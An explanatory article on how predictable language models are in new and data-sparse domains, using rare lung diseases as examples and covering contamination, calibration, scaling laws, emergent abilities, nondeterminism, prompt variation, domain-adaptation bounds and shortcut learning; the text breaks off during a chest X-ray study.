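# How predictable language models are in new domains, and what it takes to trust them where training data are scarce

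## How language models are trained and tested, and what counts as a new domain

A large language model is a computer program that writes text using statistical patterns learned from a very large collection of text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and people ask them questions about nearly every field. Developers can predict fairly well how a new model will score on average across thousands of questions. Predicting whether it will answer a particular question correctly is much harder in a field where nobody has tested it, and harder still if its training data included little relevant text.

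Two lung diseases illustrate the difference. Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), which narrows the airways and makes breathing difficult, killed 3.4 million people in 2023 and is the world's third leading cause of death, according to *Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)* (2026) by the World Health Organization (WHO). In pulmonary alveolar microlithiasis, tiny grains of calcium phosphate slowly build up in the air sacs of the lungs, according to *Pulmonary alveolar microlithiasis* on the US government health site MedlinePlus. A review by Castellana and colleagues (2015), also titled *Pulmonary alveolar microlithiasis*, searched everything published up to December 2014 and found 544 papers covering 1,022 patients worldwide. A systematic review from 2023, *New insights in the genetic variant spectrum of SLC34A2*, still put the total below 1,200. Nobody knows how many cases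 go undiagnosed, but the recorded ones amount to far fewer than one person in a million.

A model asked about COPD and microlithiasis answers both questions in equally fluent prose, even though it was trained on much less text about microlithiasis. Its training text on COPD includes textbooks, guidelines, patient leaflets, exam questions and forum posts in dozens of languages. For microlithiasis, there are perhaps a few hundred papers and the pages that repeat them, and the training text may not have included even those.

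### From training text to an answer

A model processes text as tokens, each of which is a common word or a fragment of a rarer one. "Lung" is usually one token, while "microlithiasis" may take four or five. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the developer runs text through the model, and at every position the model assigns a probability to each token that could come next. If the next token is *x*, the loss at that position is −log *p*(*x*), so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, in the direction that would have made the loss smaller. Over trillions of tokens, and without any check on whether sentences are true, the model comes to approximate its training distribution, which is the mix of text it learned from, treated as a probability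 distribution over possible texts.

Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) explain in their survey, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, that the expected adjustment to a model's parameters from a fact is proportional to how often the fact appears in the training text. Statements about COPD adjust the parameters far more often than statements about microlithiasis, and later updates from more common material can overwrite the effect of the rare statements. The model can also achieve a low loss on a rare passage by predicting the usual continuation instead of the true one. After a description of an X-ray with fine spots scattered across both lungs, for example, a usual continuation is tuberculosis. Doctors make the same mistake. Gayathri Devi, Mohan Rao and colleagues (2011), in a case report also titled *Pulmonary alveolar microlithiasis*, cite a count in which doctors had mistaken 88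 of 576 cases for tuberculosis or sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs.

Pretraining produces a program that continues text. Developers then train it to answer questions using feedback. People or other models grade its answers, and the training makes the kinds of answer that get good grades more likely. Anthropic, which makes Claude, also uses a written list of principles, its "constitution", to guide this training and to judge outputs. Graders can cover only a small sample of possible topics, and Badhe and colleagues describe that sample as heavily weighted towards common ones.

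When a user asks a question, the model computes a score *z* for every possible next token. The software converts the scores to probabilities and draws one token at random, which is called sampling, then adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of each token is proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), where *T* is a setting called temperature that controls how random the draw is. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at a temperature of 1, they have probabilities of 94% and 6% at 0.5, and 67% and 33% at 2. Near zero, the software almost always picks the most probable token. At ordinary settings, the same question can produce different answers. Many systems also discard the least probable tokens before drawing, and Badhe and colleagues note that the correct token for a rare fact is often among them.

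So far, the model has answered from its parameters alone. With retrieval, a search program first looks for documents relevant to the question and adds passages from them to the model's input, and the model then continues from the question and the passages together. Such a system depends on whether a good document exists, whether the search finds it, and whether the answer follows it. If the search found the 2015 review of microlithiasis, for example, the system would no longer depend on how well the parameters had stored that review.

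### Benchmarks, contamination and calibration

Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or cases with a scoring rule. Each question or case is called an instance, and accuracy is the share of instances a model gets right.

A benchmark score can mislead if the test questions or their answers were in the training data. Researchers call this contamination. A model may pass an exam on lung disease partly because the questions and answer key have been on the web for years, and its score is then higher than it would be on new questions. Developers could measure and publish the overlap between test and training data, but *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which graded 13 AI companies on what they disclose, found that none reported it adequately.

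A language model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. A well-calibrated model can still be uninformative. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet.

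Good calibration over a whole test can also hide bad calibration in one part of it. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, each with 90% confidence. Of the 900 about common diseases, 855 are right, and of the 100 about rare diseases, 45 are right. The model appears perfectly calibrated because 900 of its 1,000 answers are right, but its answers about rare diseases are right only 45% of the time.

### Where one domain ends and another begins

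That example depends on someone having separated the common diseases from the rare ones. A domain is a set of tasks and cases that share subject matter, vocabulary, source and users, such as routine radiology in one hospital. Domain shift is a difference between the cases a model was trained or tested on and the cases it is used on. Neither definition specifies where one domain ends and another begins.

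Language researchers have long struggled to define "domain". Plank (2016), in *What to do about non-standard (or non-canonical) language in NLP*, found no agreed definition. Some researchers used the word to mean vocabulary, others style, genre or medium. Plank proposed a space with many dimensions, including language, topic, genre and the writer's age or gender, in which each text is a point and a domain is a region with blurred edges. *Neural Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in NLP* (2020), a later survey, adopted this idea and recommended replacing "domain" with the more general word "variety".

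Plank's own experiment shows why a label such as "Twitter" is a poor guide to what a collection contains. A program trained on *Wall Street Journal* articles to mark words as nouns, verbs and so on was right on 97.9% of words in other articles from that newspaper. It scored 92.3% on one sample of Twitter posts and 67.2% on another. About half the words in the harder sample had never appeared in the training articles, against 28% in the easier one. The program is far smaller than a current language model and its scores are out of date, but two collections with the same name can still differ this much.

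Even a single disease, such as COPD, can include several domains that are new to a model. A model that handles COPD well in English may be used in Amharic, or in a hospital whose notes use different abbreviations. Smoking accounts for over 70% of cases in high-income countries but only 30–40% in low- and middle-income ones, where smoke from household fuel is a major cause, so questions that suit one clinic may not suit another. WHO is now writing new guidelines for COPD in primary care, and a model trained before they appear will have only the old advice in its parameters. A claim that a model "works in medicine", or even "works for COPD", means little unless it specifies the languages, clinics, patients and dates it covers.

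### Four kinds of sparse data

Data are sparse when a model has too few relevant training examples to learn something dependably. Rare diseases show how uneven the supply of data can be. In *Estimating cumulative point prevalence of rare diseases*, Nguengang Wakap, Lambert and colleagues (2019) analysed 3,585 rare diseases from Orphanet, a Europe-based reference database. About 84.5% of them affect fewer than one person in a million, and for 2,840 the database had only reports of single cases or families. A pattern like this, in which very many items each appear rarely, is called a long tail.

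A test can miss the rarest cases almost entirely. In *The estimated burden of rare diseases in South Africa using Orphanet* (2026), 84% of the diseases together account for about 0.4% of the country's rare-disease patients. A benchmark of 1,000 such patients, chosen at random, would include about four with any of these diseases. The paper relies on the same database, so it is not independent confirmation.

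The word "sparse" covers four situations, which call for different remedies:

- Few mentions of a fact. The gene behind microlithiasis, SLC34A2, is an example.
- Few examples of a task. Textbooks may describe a disease fully while few documents show a specialist working through a diagnosis step by step. Badhe and colleagues count diagnostic workflows and legal procedures among the skills that people seldom write down.
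- Little text in a language. Amharic is one case. The software that divides text into tokens adds to the problem, because it usually keeps common English words whole and breaks words from less-used languages into many fragments.
- Few records of a group of people. Nguengang Wakap and colleagues lacked data on rare diseases from much of India, China, South America and Africa, and most of the published studies came from Europe and North America.

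Training data can be abundant on a subject as a whole but scarce on parts of it. There is plenty of English text about chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), but nearly 90% of COPD deaths before the age of 70 occur in low- and middle-income countries. WHO notes that clinics there often lack the breathing test that confirms the diagnosis, so they may miss the disease. Retrieval can supply facts that someone has written down, and developers can generate artificial examples of a task, as OpenAI does for its models where real ones are scarce. Neither method creates records of patients who were never diagnosed.

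### Why outsiders cannot tell what is new to a model

To find out whether a case was new to a model, a user would need to check the model's training text. *Common Corpus* (2025), a paper on openly usable training data, reports that even the very small model Qwen 3 0.6B was trained on 36 trillion tokens. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, a person reading 250 words a minute without sleep would need about 200,000 years to read them. A computer could search such a collection, but most developers keep theirs private. Wan and colleagues found that training data is among the subjects companies disclose least about. The companies' average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the researchers had changed both the questions and the list of companies, so the two scores are not strictly comparable.

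The European Union's AI Act requires companies to publish a summary of the content they used to train a general-purpose model, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) explains that the summaries are mainly meant to help people enforce their rights, such as copyright, and that the Act requires them to be broad in scope rather than technically detailed. Even a fully compliant summary might therefore not show a doctor what the training data contained about microlithiasis.

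OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports "More than 10 trillion tokens" of text, the highest of three bands on the official form. It names one public dataset, the web archive Common Crawl, and describes the websites that OpenAI's own crawler visited only by type, such as academic repositories and government resources. It mentions "strong English coverage" but gives no percentages for any language. xAI selected the same band in its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026). The band has no upper limit, and Kieran Maynard, who collects these summaries, found that it also includes a model with only three billion parameters.

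Researchers at Trinity College Dublin grade the summaries in the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*. They have found 80 summaries and list 46 models that they believe should have one but do not. GPT-6 Astra's summary received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. The top grades went mostly to small open projects. In August, the lab complained in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that most companies using Common Crawl did not say which version they used, so no one could check the archive for a given page.

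A few developers publish all their training data. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) presents an eight-terabyte collection of openly licensed text from 30 sources, and two models trained on it that compete with Llama 1 and 2, which are several generations old. Anyone can search that collection for "microlithiasis" and count the results, but nobody outside OpenAI can do the same for GPT-6 Astra's training data. The count would still need interpretation, since a passage may describe the disease without naming it, and a patient may have a combination of familiar symptoms that no document records.

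## What can be predicted about a model: average scores, single answers and repeated answers

Someone who cannot inspect a model's training data can still try to forecast how the model will do. Predictability is how well an observer can forecast a model's success or behaviour before seeing its output. A claim that a model is predictable has to specify who is forecasting, what they know, and what they are forecasting. A developer with results from dozens of smaller models may forecast a new model's average score closely. A doctor with one question about microlithiasis and no results from testing the model has much less information to base a forecast on, even if both are using the same model.

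Users can feel confident about what a system will do and still predict it badly. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) develops a scale for measuring how predictable a system feels to its users. In its early surveys of online workers, one person expected a system to become more predictable with experience, while another wondered what the point of a system would be if it were too predictable.

### Predictable, accurate, reliable and random

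If a model always gets one topic wrong, anyone who knows this can predict every failure on that topic. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022), which draws on rounds of questions to experts, separates predictability from reliability because a failure can be predictable. Reliability is the extent to which a system does or does not fail.

Randomness is also distinct from unpredictability. A model might choose at random among five correct ways of phrasing an answer, and we could still predict that the answer would be right, though not how it would be worded. A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input, but that output can be impossible to foresee. For example, nobody can work out how a program that scrambles passwords for storage will scramble a given password without running it.

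Suppose Model A and Model B each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. Model A's 200 errors are all on drug interactions, and it gets every question on that topic wrong. Model B's errors follow no pattern that anyone has found. An observer who knows only the average forecasts an 80% chance of success on every question. To score the forecasts, count a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and square the gap between the forecast and the result:

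- For each correct answer, the squared error is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04.
- For each wrong answer, it is (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64.
- The average is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16 for both models.

Suppose the observer also learns each question's topic and each model's record by topic. The observer can then forecast 0% for Model A on drug interactions and 100% on everything else, and the squared error falls to zero. Knowing the topic doesn't improve the forecasts for Model B, so the error stays at 0.16. The two models are equally accurate, but a hospital could use Model A more safely by sending questions about drug interactions to a pharmacist.

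Model B's failures may seem to lack a pattern only because nobody has noticed one yet. If someone discovers that it fails exactly when a question contains a double negative, it becomes as predictable as Model A, even though Model B itself hasn't changed.

The 80% figure also holds only for the mix of questions in the test. In a clinic where 60% of questions are about drug interactions, Model A would be right only 40% of the time. An observer who still forecast 80% for every question would have an average squared error of 0.40, while one who based each forecast on the question's topic would have an error of zero.

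### Training loss

A language model's most predictable property is its average loss in predicting the next token. A scaling law is a formula that relates this loss to the resources used in training. A simple version is *L* = (*c*/*N*)^*a*, where *L* is the loss, *N* is the number of parameters, and *c* and *a* are positive constants that researchers estimate from smaller models. If *a* is 0.1, every tenfold increase in parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.79, so a loss of 3.0 falls to 2.4 and then to 1.9. On a graph with logarithmic axes, loss against number of parameters is a straight line. A developer can fit this line to small models and use it to estimate the loss of a large one before paying to train it.

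Similar formulas relate loss to the amount of training text and to compute, the number of arithmetic operations in training. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic compare parameters, text and compute to the ingredients of a chemical reaction, where too little of one limits the gain from the others. They argue that these formulas made large models a safer investment because a company could calculate in advance what its money would buy.

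They also argue that a model's specific abilities and outputs remain hard to predict. Their best-known example is three-digit addition by GPT-3, a family of OpenAI models from 2020. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of sums right, the version with 13 billion got 8%, and the version with 175 billion got 80%. Someone who had tested only the small versions would have had little reason to expect 80% from the largest.

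Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to forecast than a single day. The loss is an average over all kinds of text, and any one task makes up a tiny part of it. If one training token in a hundred million concerns microlithiasis, a model could go from always wrong to always right about the disease without a visible change in its overall loss.

Some of a model's abilities remain unknown until someone tests for them. To demonstrate this, Ganguli and colleagues gave language models short descriptions of defendants in Florida and asked which would reoffend, a use the researchers oppose. Their largest model, which nobody had built for this task, was right 63% of the time, close to the 66% achieved by COMPAS, a program designed for it. The model also had an unintended bias. When the descriptions included race, it wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21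 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones.

Loss can also become a poor guide to test scores. Developers usually measure it on text set aside from the same mix as the training data, so when the mix changes, the same loss can correspond to a different level of ability. In *SuperValid*, Sun, Tian and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this by measuring loss on 86,102 passages written for the purpose. They used language models to extract the main concepts from the questions in 16 benchmarks, find related web pages and rewrite them as passages in six domains, including mathematics, coding and general knowledge.

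A model's loss on these passages predicted its average score in the matching domain with a mean squared error of about 0.0015, or a typical error of about 4 percentage points. When the researchers switched to a different mix of data partway through training, the relationship between ordinary loss and scores jumped, while the relationship between loss on these passages and scores stayed steady. However, the method needs existing benchmark questions, so it would be of little use in a field that has none, and the researchers tried it only in domains that have many.

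### The dispute over sudden abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects dozens of cases, including GPT-3's arithmetic, in which a score stayed near zero or chance as models grew and then rose sharply. The paper defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. By this definition, no one can forecast an emergent ability simply by extending the trend from smaller models.

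Experts can misjudge why a model fails. Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one worked example, and its developers suggested that the model's basic design might be the reason. Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and no major change to that design, later scored well above chance.

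*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the jumps come mainly from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and the model has a probability *p* of getting each digit right, independently of the others. The chance of getting the whole answer right is then *p*⁵, while the expected number of wrong digits is 5(1 − *p*).

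| Chance that each digit is right | Chance that all five are right | Expected number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 95% | 0.05 |

As *p* rises, the number of wrong digits falls steadily, but the share of fully correct answers stays low at first and then climbs quickly. The three researchers acknowledge that digits are not independent, but the formula still produces curves much like the published ones.

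The researchers then tested the idea on GPT-3 models. When they scored the same answers by counting wrong digits instead of fully correct sums, performance improved smoothly with model size instead of jumping. Small tests had also hidden some of the models' ability. A model that gets one sum in a thousand right will usually score zero on a test of 100 sums, and when the researchers added more questions, even the smallest GPT-3 model did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

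Wei and colleagues had already considered part of this argument. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers fell while the ordinary scores were still flat. But they said this did not explain the jumps in scores or help predict the model size at which they would occur.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects to one of the smooth measures, the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used for multiple-choice questions. The score adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the options, and it can fall without any gain in ability. Suppose each question has four options and the correct one is equally often A, B, C or D. A model that always gives A a probability of 100% has an average error of 1.5. A model that gives each option 25% has an error of 0.75, half as much, although neither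 model's probabilities depend on the question.

According to a passage quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), the same paper also found that abilities appear once the training loss falls to a certain threshold, and that this threshold remains even when smooth measures are used. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested.

The all-or-nothing score often matters most to someone deciding whether to rely on a model, because a drug dose with four correct digits out of five is still wrong. The smooth measures are more useful for forecasting. A developer who sees the chance of a correct digit rise from 50% to 70% can expect the share of correct sums to climb soon, even though the model still gets most sums wrong.

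### Forecasting scores from the training budget

More recent work forecasts benchmark scores directly from compute. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used results from about 7,000 versions of models released between 2022 and 2026. For each of six benchmarks, they estimated the score that only 2% of models with a given amount of pretraining compute exceed. This near-best score follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. At 10²⁴ operations, the estimates are 83% for following instructions, 54% for difficult mathematics and 42% for graduate-level science questions.

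Zhang and colleagues chose the 98% level over the single best score because the best score can be a fluke. One model based on Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, scored 83% on a set of hard reasoning tasks, while the next-best model with the same base scored 36%. The model that scored 83% had "Benchmaxx" in its name. They did not investigate the cause, but they note that an isolated result like this can come from training aimed at the benchmark or from leaked test questions.

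To test the curves as forecasts, the researchers fitted each one to models from one period and checked it against models from the next, covering four periods up to March 2025. If a curve is right, 98% of the new models should score at or below it. On four of the six benchmarks, the share was within two percentage points of 98%. The test is lenient on curves that are too high, because the share can exceed the target by at most two points, even when every model scores below the curve. The researchers also tracked a penalty that increases as a curve rises further above the scores, and it stayed stable on the same four benchmarks.

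Using compute to predict scores reduced the average error across all six benchmarks only moderately, to 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line, which gives the same prediction at every level of compute.

The forecasts drifted most on difficult mathematics and, to a lesser extent, on following instructions, where newer models scored above the forecast curves more often than expected. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the near-best mathematics score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of their data to 94% at the end, while the near-best score on a test of broad knowledge rose from 15% to 52%. Training after pretraining raises scores most in mathematics and instruction-following, so a forecast based only on the pretraining budget does not account for improvements in those later methods. Such forecasts seem safest for knowledge tests, but even there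 they depend on developers not finding a much better way to train.

These curves describe what good developers have achieved with a given budget, and a particular model may score far lower. They also apply to whole benchmarks, so a forecast of 42% on science questions doesn't show which questions the model will get right. Forecasting single answers requires information about each question.

### Asking the same question again

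Because the software normally draws tokens at random, a model that has answered a question correctly may give a different answer the next time. The output often varies even at a temperature of zero, where there is no random draw and it should be the same every time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the main cause of this variation to the number of other people using the server.

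Computers round the results of calculations to a limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

A server handles requests from many users in batches, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The software divides up the model's sums differently depending on the batch size, which changes the rounding and slightly changes the scores for the next token. This usually doesn't affect the output, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one scores higher. Every later token is then predicted from a different text.

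To measure the effect, Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are true, and the experiment did not measure whether later differences affected accuracy.

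The company then rewrote the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of the sums, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the rewritten software took 42 seconds to process 1,000 requests, compared with 26 seconds before the change.

Here, too, predictability depends on the observer. The operator of an unmodified server could reproduce an answer by running the same set of requests again. An ordinary user cannot see the other requests, so the variation looks random. Removing this variation makes a model's behaviour easier to check, but a model that is wrong about microlithiasis would then give the same wrong answer every time.

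### Asking in different words

Two people rarely phrase a request in the same way, and small changes in wording can affect the answer even when the software always picks the most probable token. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) took 48 requests for texts of a given length and varied the number of words requested. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" was enough to make Qwen3-8B, a small model, fail many of the requests.

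For their main study, they used IFEval, a benchmark of 541 requests with requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit or a particular format. They used a language model to write nine variants of each request, three of each kind:

- Rephrasings asked for the same thing in different words.
- Additions included an extra requirement that did not conflict with the original ones.
- Reconfigurations changed a detail, such as asking for around 450 words instead of at least 400, or set a similar requirement in a different task.

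The researchers tested 46 models on 541 cases, each with an original version and nine variants. Their measure, reliable@10, is the share of cases in which a model meets the requirements in all ten versions.

| Model | Original request only | All ten versions | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 78.4% | 18.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 71.0% | 22.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6% | 27.9% | 54.7% |
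| Qwen3 0.6B | 58.0% | 22.2% | 61.8% |

GPT-5, which newer models have since replaced, did best. It failed about 4% of the original requests, but in about 22% of cases it failed at least one of the ten versions. The gap between GPT-5 and the weakest model, Qwen3 0.6B, grew from 38 percentage points on the original requests to 56 when a model had to pass all ten versions. Google's Gemma 3 27B ranked 17th among the open models on the original requests but 7th on all ten versions, so the usual benchmark score would have been a poor guide to which model handled variation best.

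Some of the fall comes from the stricter rule, since passing ten tests is harder than passing one. If GPT-5 had an independent 95.9% chance of passing each version, it would pass all ten in about 66% of cases, well below its actual 78.4%. For Qwen3 0.6B, the same calculation gives 0.4%, while the actual figure is 22.2%. A model that fails one version of a request is therefore more likely to fail the others, so trying a few versions gives a forecaster some information about the rest.

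Rephrasing alone reduced performance less than the other changes did. GPT-5 passed the original and all three rephrasings in 90.4% of cases, compared with 88.7% for reconfigurations and 86.5% for added requirements. Reconfigurations and added requirements also change the task slightly, so wording alone does not explain the overall drop.

The study covered only English and checked whether answers met the stated requirements, not whether they were true, so a text about microlithiasis could have the right number of words and still be wrong about the disease. Dong and colleagues improved the results by generating several answers and using a program to pick one that passed. With three attempts at each version, the small model Qwen3-4B overtook Llama 3.3 70B, the best of the open models. This method requires a quick and reliable way to check answers, which is easy for a word limit but much harder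 for a diagnosis.

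## Why good results in one domain do not guarantee good results in another

Rewording a request leaves the subject and the users the same. People who adopt a language model often rely on a much bigger step. Suppose a hospital tests a model on 1,000 questions about COPD from its own clinic and finds that 92% of the answers are right. It then concludes that the model will do about as well at a clinic in another country, or on microlithiasis. That conclusion needs several premises:

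- The 92% is a fair measure of how the model does in the first clinic. Contamination, for example, would make it too high.
- The new cases resemble the old ones, or differ only in ways that don't affect how well the model answers.
- The same case has the same right answer in both places. In a tuberculosis clinic, "fine spots across both lungs" usually means tuberculosis. In a centre that studies families with microlithiasis, the same words usually mean microlithiasis.
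- The model got its answers right by a method that also works on the new cases.

All 1,000 questions come from the first clinic, so the score gives no information about how cases elsewhere differ or whether the model's method will still work there.

### A ceiling on the error in a new domain

Under certain conditions, it is possible to prove how far the error can rise. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, study programs that answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has COPD. They define a domain as a probability distribution over cases together with a rule that gives the right answer to each case. A program learns in a source domain, and someone then uses it in a target domain. Leaving aside the uncertainty that comes from small samples, their result is:

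target error ≤ source error + ½*d* + λ

The source error is the share of cases the program gets wrong in the old domain.

The divergence, *d*, measures how far apart the two domains are for the kinds of rule the program could have learned. Suppose one rule diagnoses COPD in every smoker with a lasting cough, and another diagnoses it in everyone with a lasting cough. They give different diagnoses only for non-smokers with a lasting cough. If these people make up 10% of patients at a city clinic and 22% at a rural clinic where many families cook over wood fires, the gap is 12 percentage points. The divergence is twice the largest gap that any pair of rules produces, so if no other pair has a larger one, ½*d* is 0.12.

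λ (lambda) concerns the single rule that does best across both domains. It is that rule's error in the source plus its error in the target. If the best rule is wrong about 2% of city patients and 3% of rural ones, λ is 0.05. λ is large when the same description calls for different answers in the two places, because then no single rule can do well in both.

Now suppose the program is wrong about 5% of city patients. The formula gives a ceiling of 5 + 12 + 5 = 22% for the rural clinic. The reasoning behind it takes three steps:

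1. In the city, the program is wrong about 5% of patients and the best rule about 2%, so the two give different answers for at most 7%.
2. Disagreement between two rules can grow by at most 12 points from the city to the countryside, so the program and the best rule differ on at most 19% of rural patients.
3. Where they agree, the program is wrong only if the best rule is wrong too, which happens for at most 3% of rural patients. The program is therefore wrong about at most 22%.

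The program might still do better in the countryside than in the city, since 22% is only an upper limit on its error rate there. If ½*d* were 0.9, the limit would reach 100% and would not rule out any error rate.

Researchers can estimate *d* without knowing the right answers. Ben-David and colleagues suggest training a second program to tell which domain each case came from. In a simpler version of their measure, the divergence is 0 if the second program does no better than chance and 2, the maximum, if it is always right.

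*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out that the divergence between two domains can depend on the kind of program. A more flexible program can learn more rules, which may increase the largest gap between a pair of them but cannot reduce it. However, the extra rules may include one that does better in both domains and so lowers λ.

It is rarely possible to compute the ceiling for a language model, because outsiders don't have the training text to compare with the new cases. The theorem also applies only to yes-or-no answers, whereas a language model writes free text, and several different answers may be acceptable.

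When researchers estimate *d* from a sample, they also have to add a margin for error that grows with the flexibility of the set of rules. Flexibility is measured here by the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the rules can label in every possible way. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and a million cases from each domain, the margin at 95% confidence is 0.68. Researchers would need far more cases to get a useful result for a model with billions of parameters.

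Ben-David and colleagues assume that λ is small, but computing it requires correct answers from the new domain. Anyone with enough of them to check that assumption could use them to test the model directly.

### Underspecification: equal scores, different behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on new cases from the training domain. Such a process is like the equation *x* + *y* = 10, which has many solutions, including 5 and 5, and 9 and 1. Checking only the sum cannot distinguish these two solutions, even though their products are 25 and 9.

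Developers usually start training a model from random parameters, which a computer generates from a starting value called a seed. Models trained from different seeds end up with different parameters and may use different methods. These methods are about equally accurate on cases like the training data, so a test on such cases doesn't distinguish the models. In a new domain, the methods can give different answers.

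D'Amour and colleagues showed this with a program that looks for diabetic eye damage in photographs of the retina. They trained ten copies that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of the final training stage, then tested them on photographs from a type of camera that was missing from the training data. The copies' accuracy varied more on the new camera than on the standard test. Two copies had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one. The new-camera test had only 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard test, but the researchers calculated that sample size alone was unlikely to explain the difference.

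Language models behaved the same way. The researchers pretrained five copies of BERT, an early Google model with 340 million parameters. From each copy, they trained 20 separate models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on an ordinary test.

The researchers then tested the models on sentences where a common shortcut fails. In the training examples, a sentence often follows from another that shares most of its words. But "The nurse thanked the surgeon" doesn't imply "The surgeon thanked the nurse". On most tests of this sort, the models' scores varied far more than on the ordinary test. The correlation between scores on the shared-words test and the ordinary test was only 0.07, where 1 would mean identical rankings of the models and 0 would mean unrelated rankings.

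Another 100 BERT models were tested on identifying whom a pronoun referred to, and each had an accuracy between 96.0% and 96.5%. They differed much more in how far they relied on stereotypes about jobs. The correlation between a model's preference for "she" over "he" and the actual share of women in a job ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across the models. A model's accuracy had no noticeable relationship to how much it relied on stereotypes.

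A test result applies only to the trained model that was tested. If a developer retrains the model on the same data and the new version gets the same score, a hospital still cannot assume that it will handle unusual cases as the old one did. Few developers could afford to train a current language model 100 times, so it is hard to know how much the handling of unusual cases varies between training runs of today's models.

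### Shortcuts: the hospital in the X-ray

In those experiments, sound methods and shortcuts scored about equally well, and chance influenced which ones a model learned. But sometimes the training data favour the shortcut, and then every copy of the model is likely to learn it. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer program that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The marks were a good clue in the training data, but they would be missing from photographs of patients no doctor had examined yet.

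A shortcut of this kind can raise a program's score in familiar hospitals without helping elsewhere, as a study of pneumonia shows. *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) draws on 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions. Signs of pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, but in only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from a network in Indiana.

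The researchers measured performance by the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the probability that the program gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A program trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

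Much of the higher figure could have come from recognising the hospital. A rule based only on the hospital, which ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH one, had an AUC of 0.861. This worked because about 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from NIH.

The researchers trained a program to recognise the hospital from the image alone. It correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. Its clues included the labels that mark the left or right side of the patient's body. For programs that can separate two hospitals this easily, the divergence defined by Ben-David and colleagues is close to its maximum, so the upper limit on the error is too high to exclude any error rate.

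Zech and colleagues found the most direct evidence for the shortcut by varying how common pneumonia was among each hospital's patients in the training data. Each training set had 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH, and 5% of the 20,000 had pneumonia.

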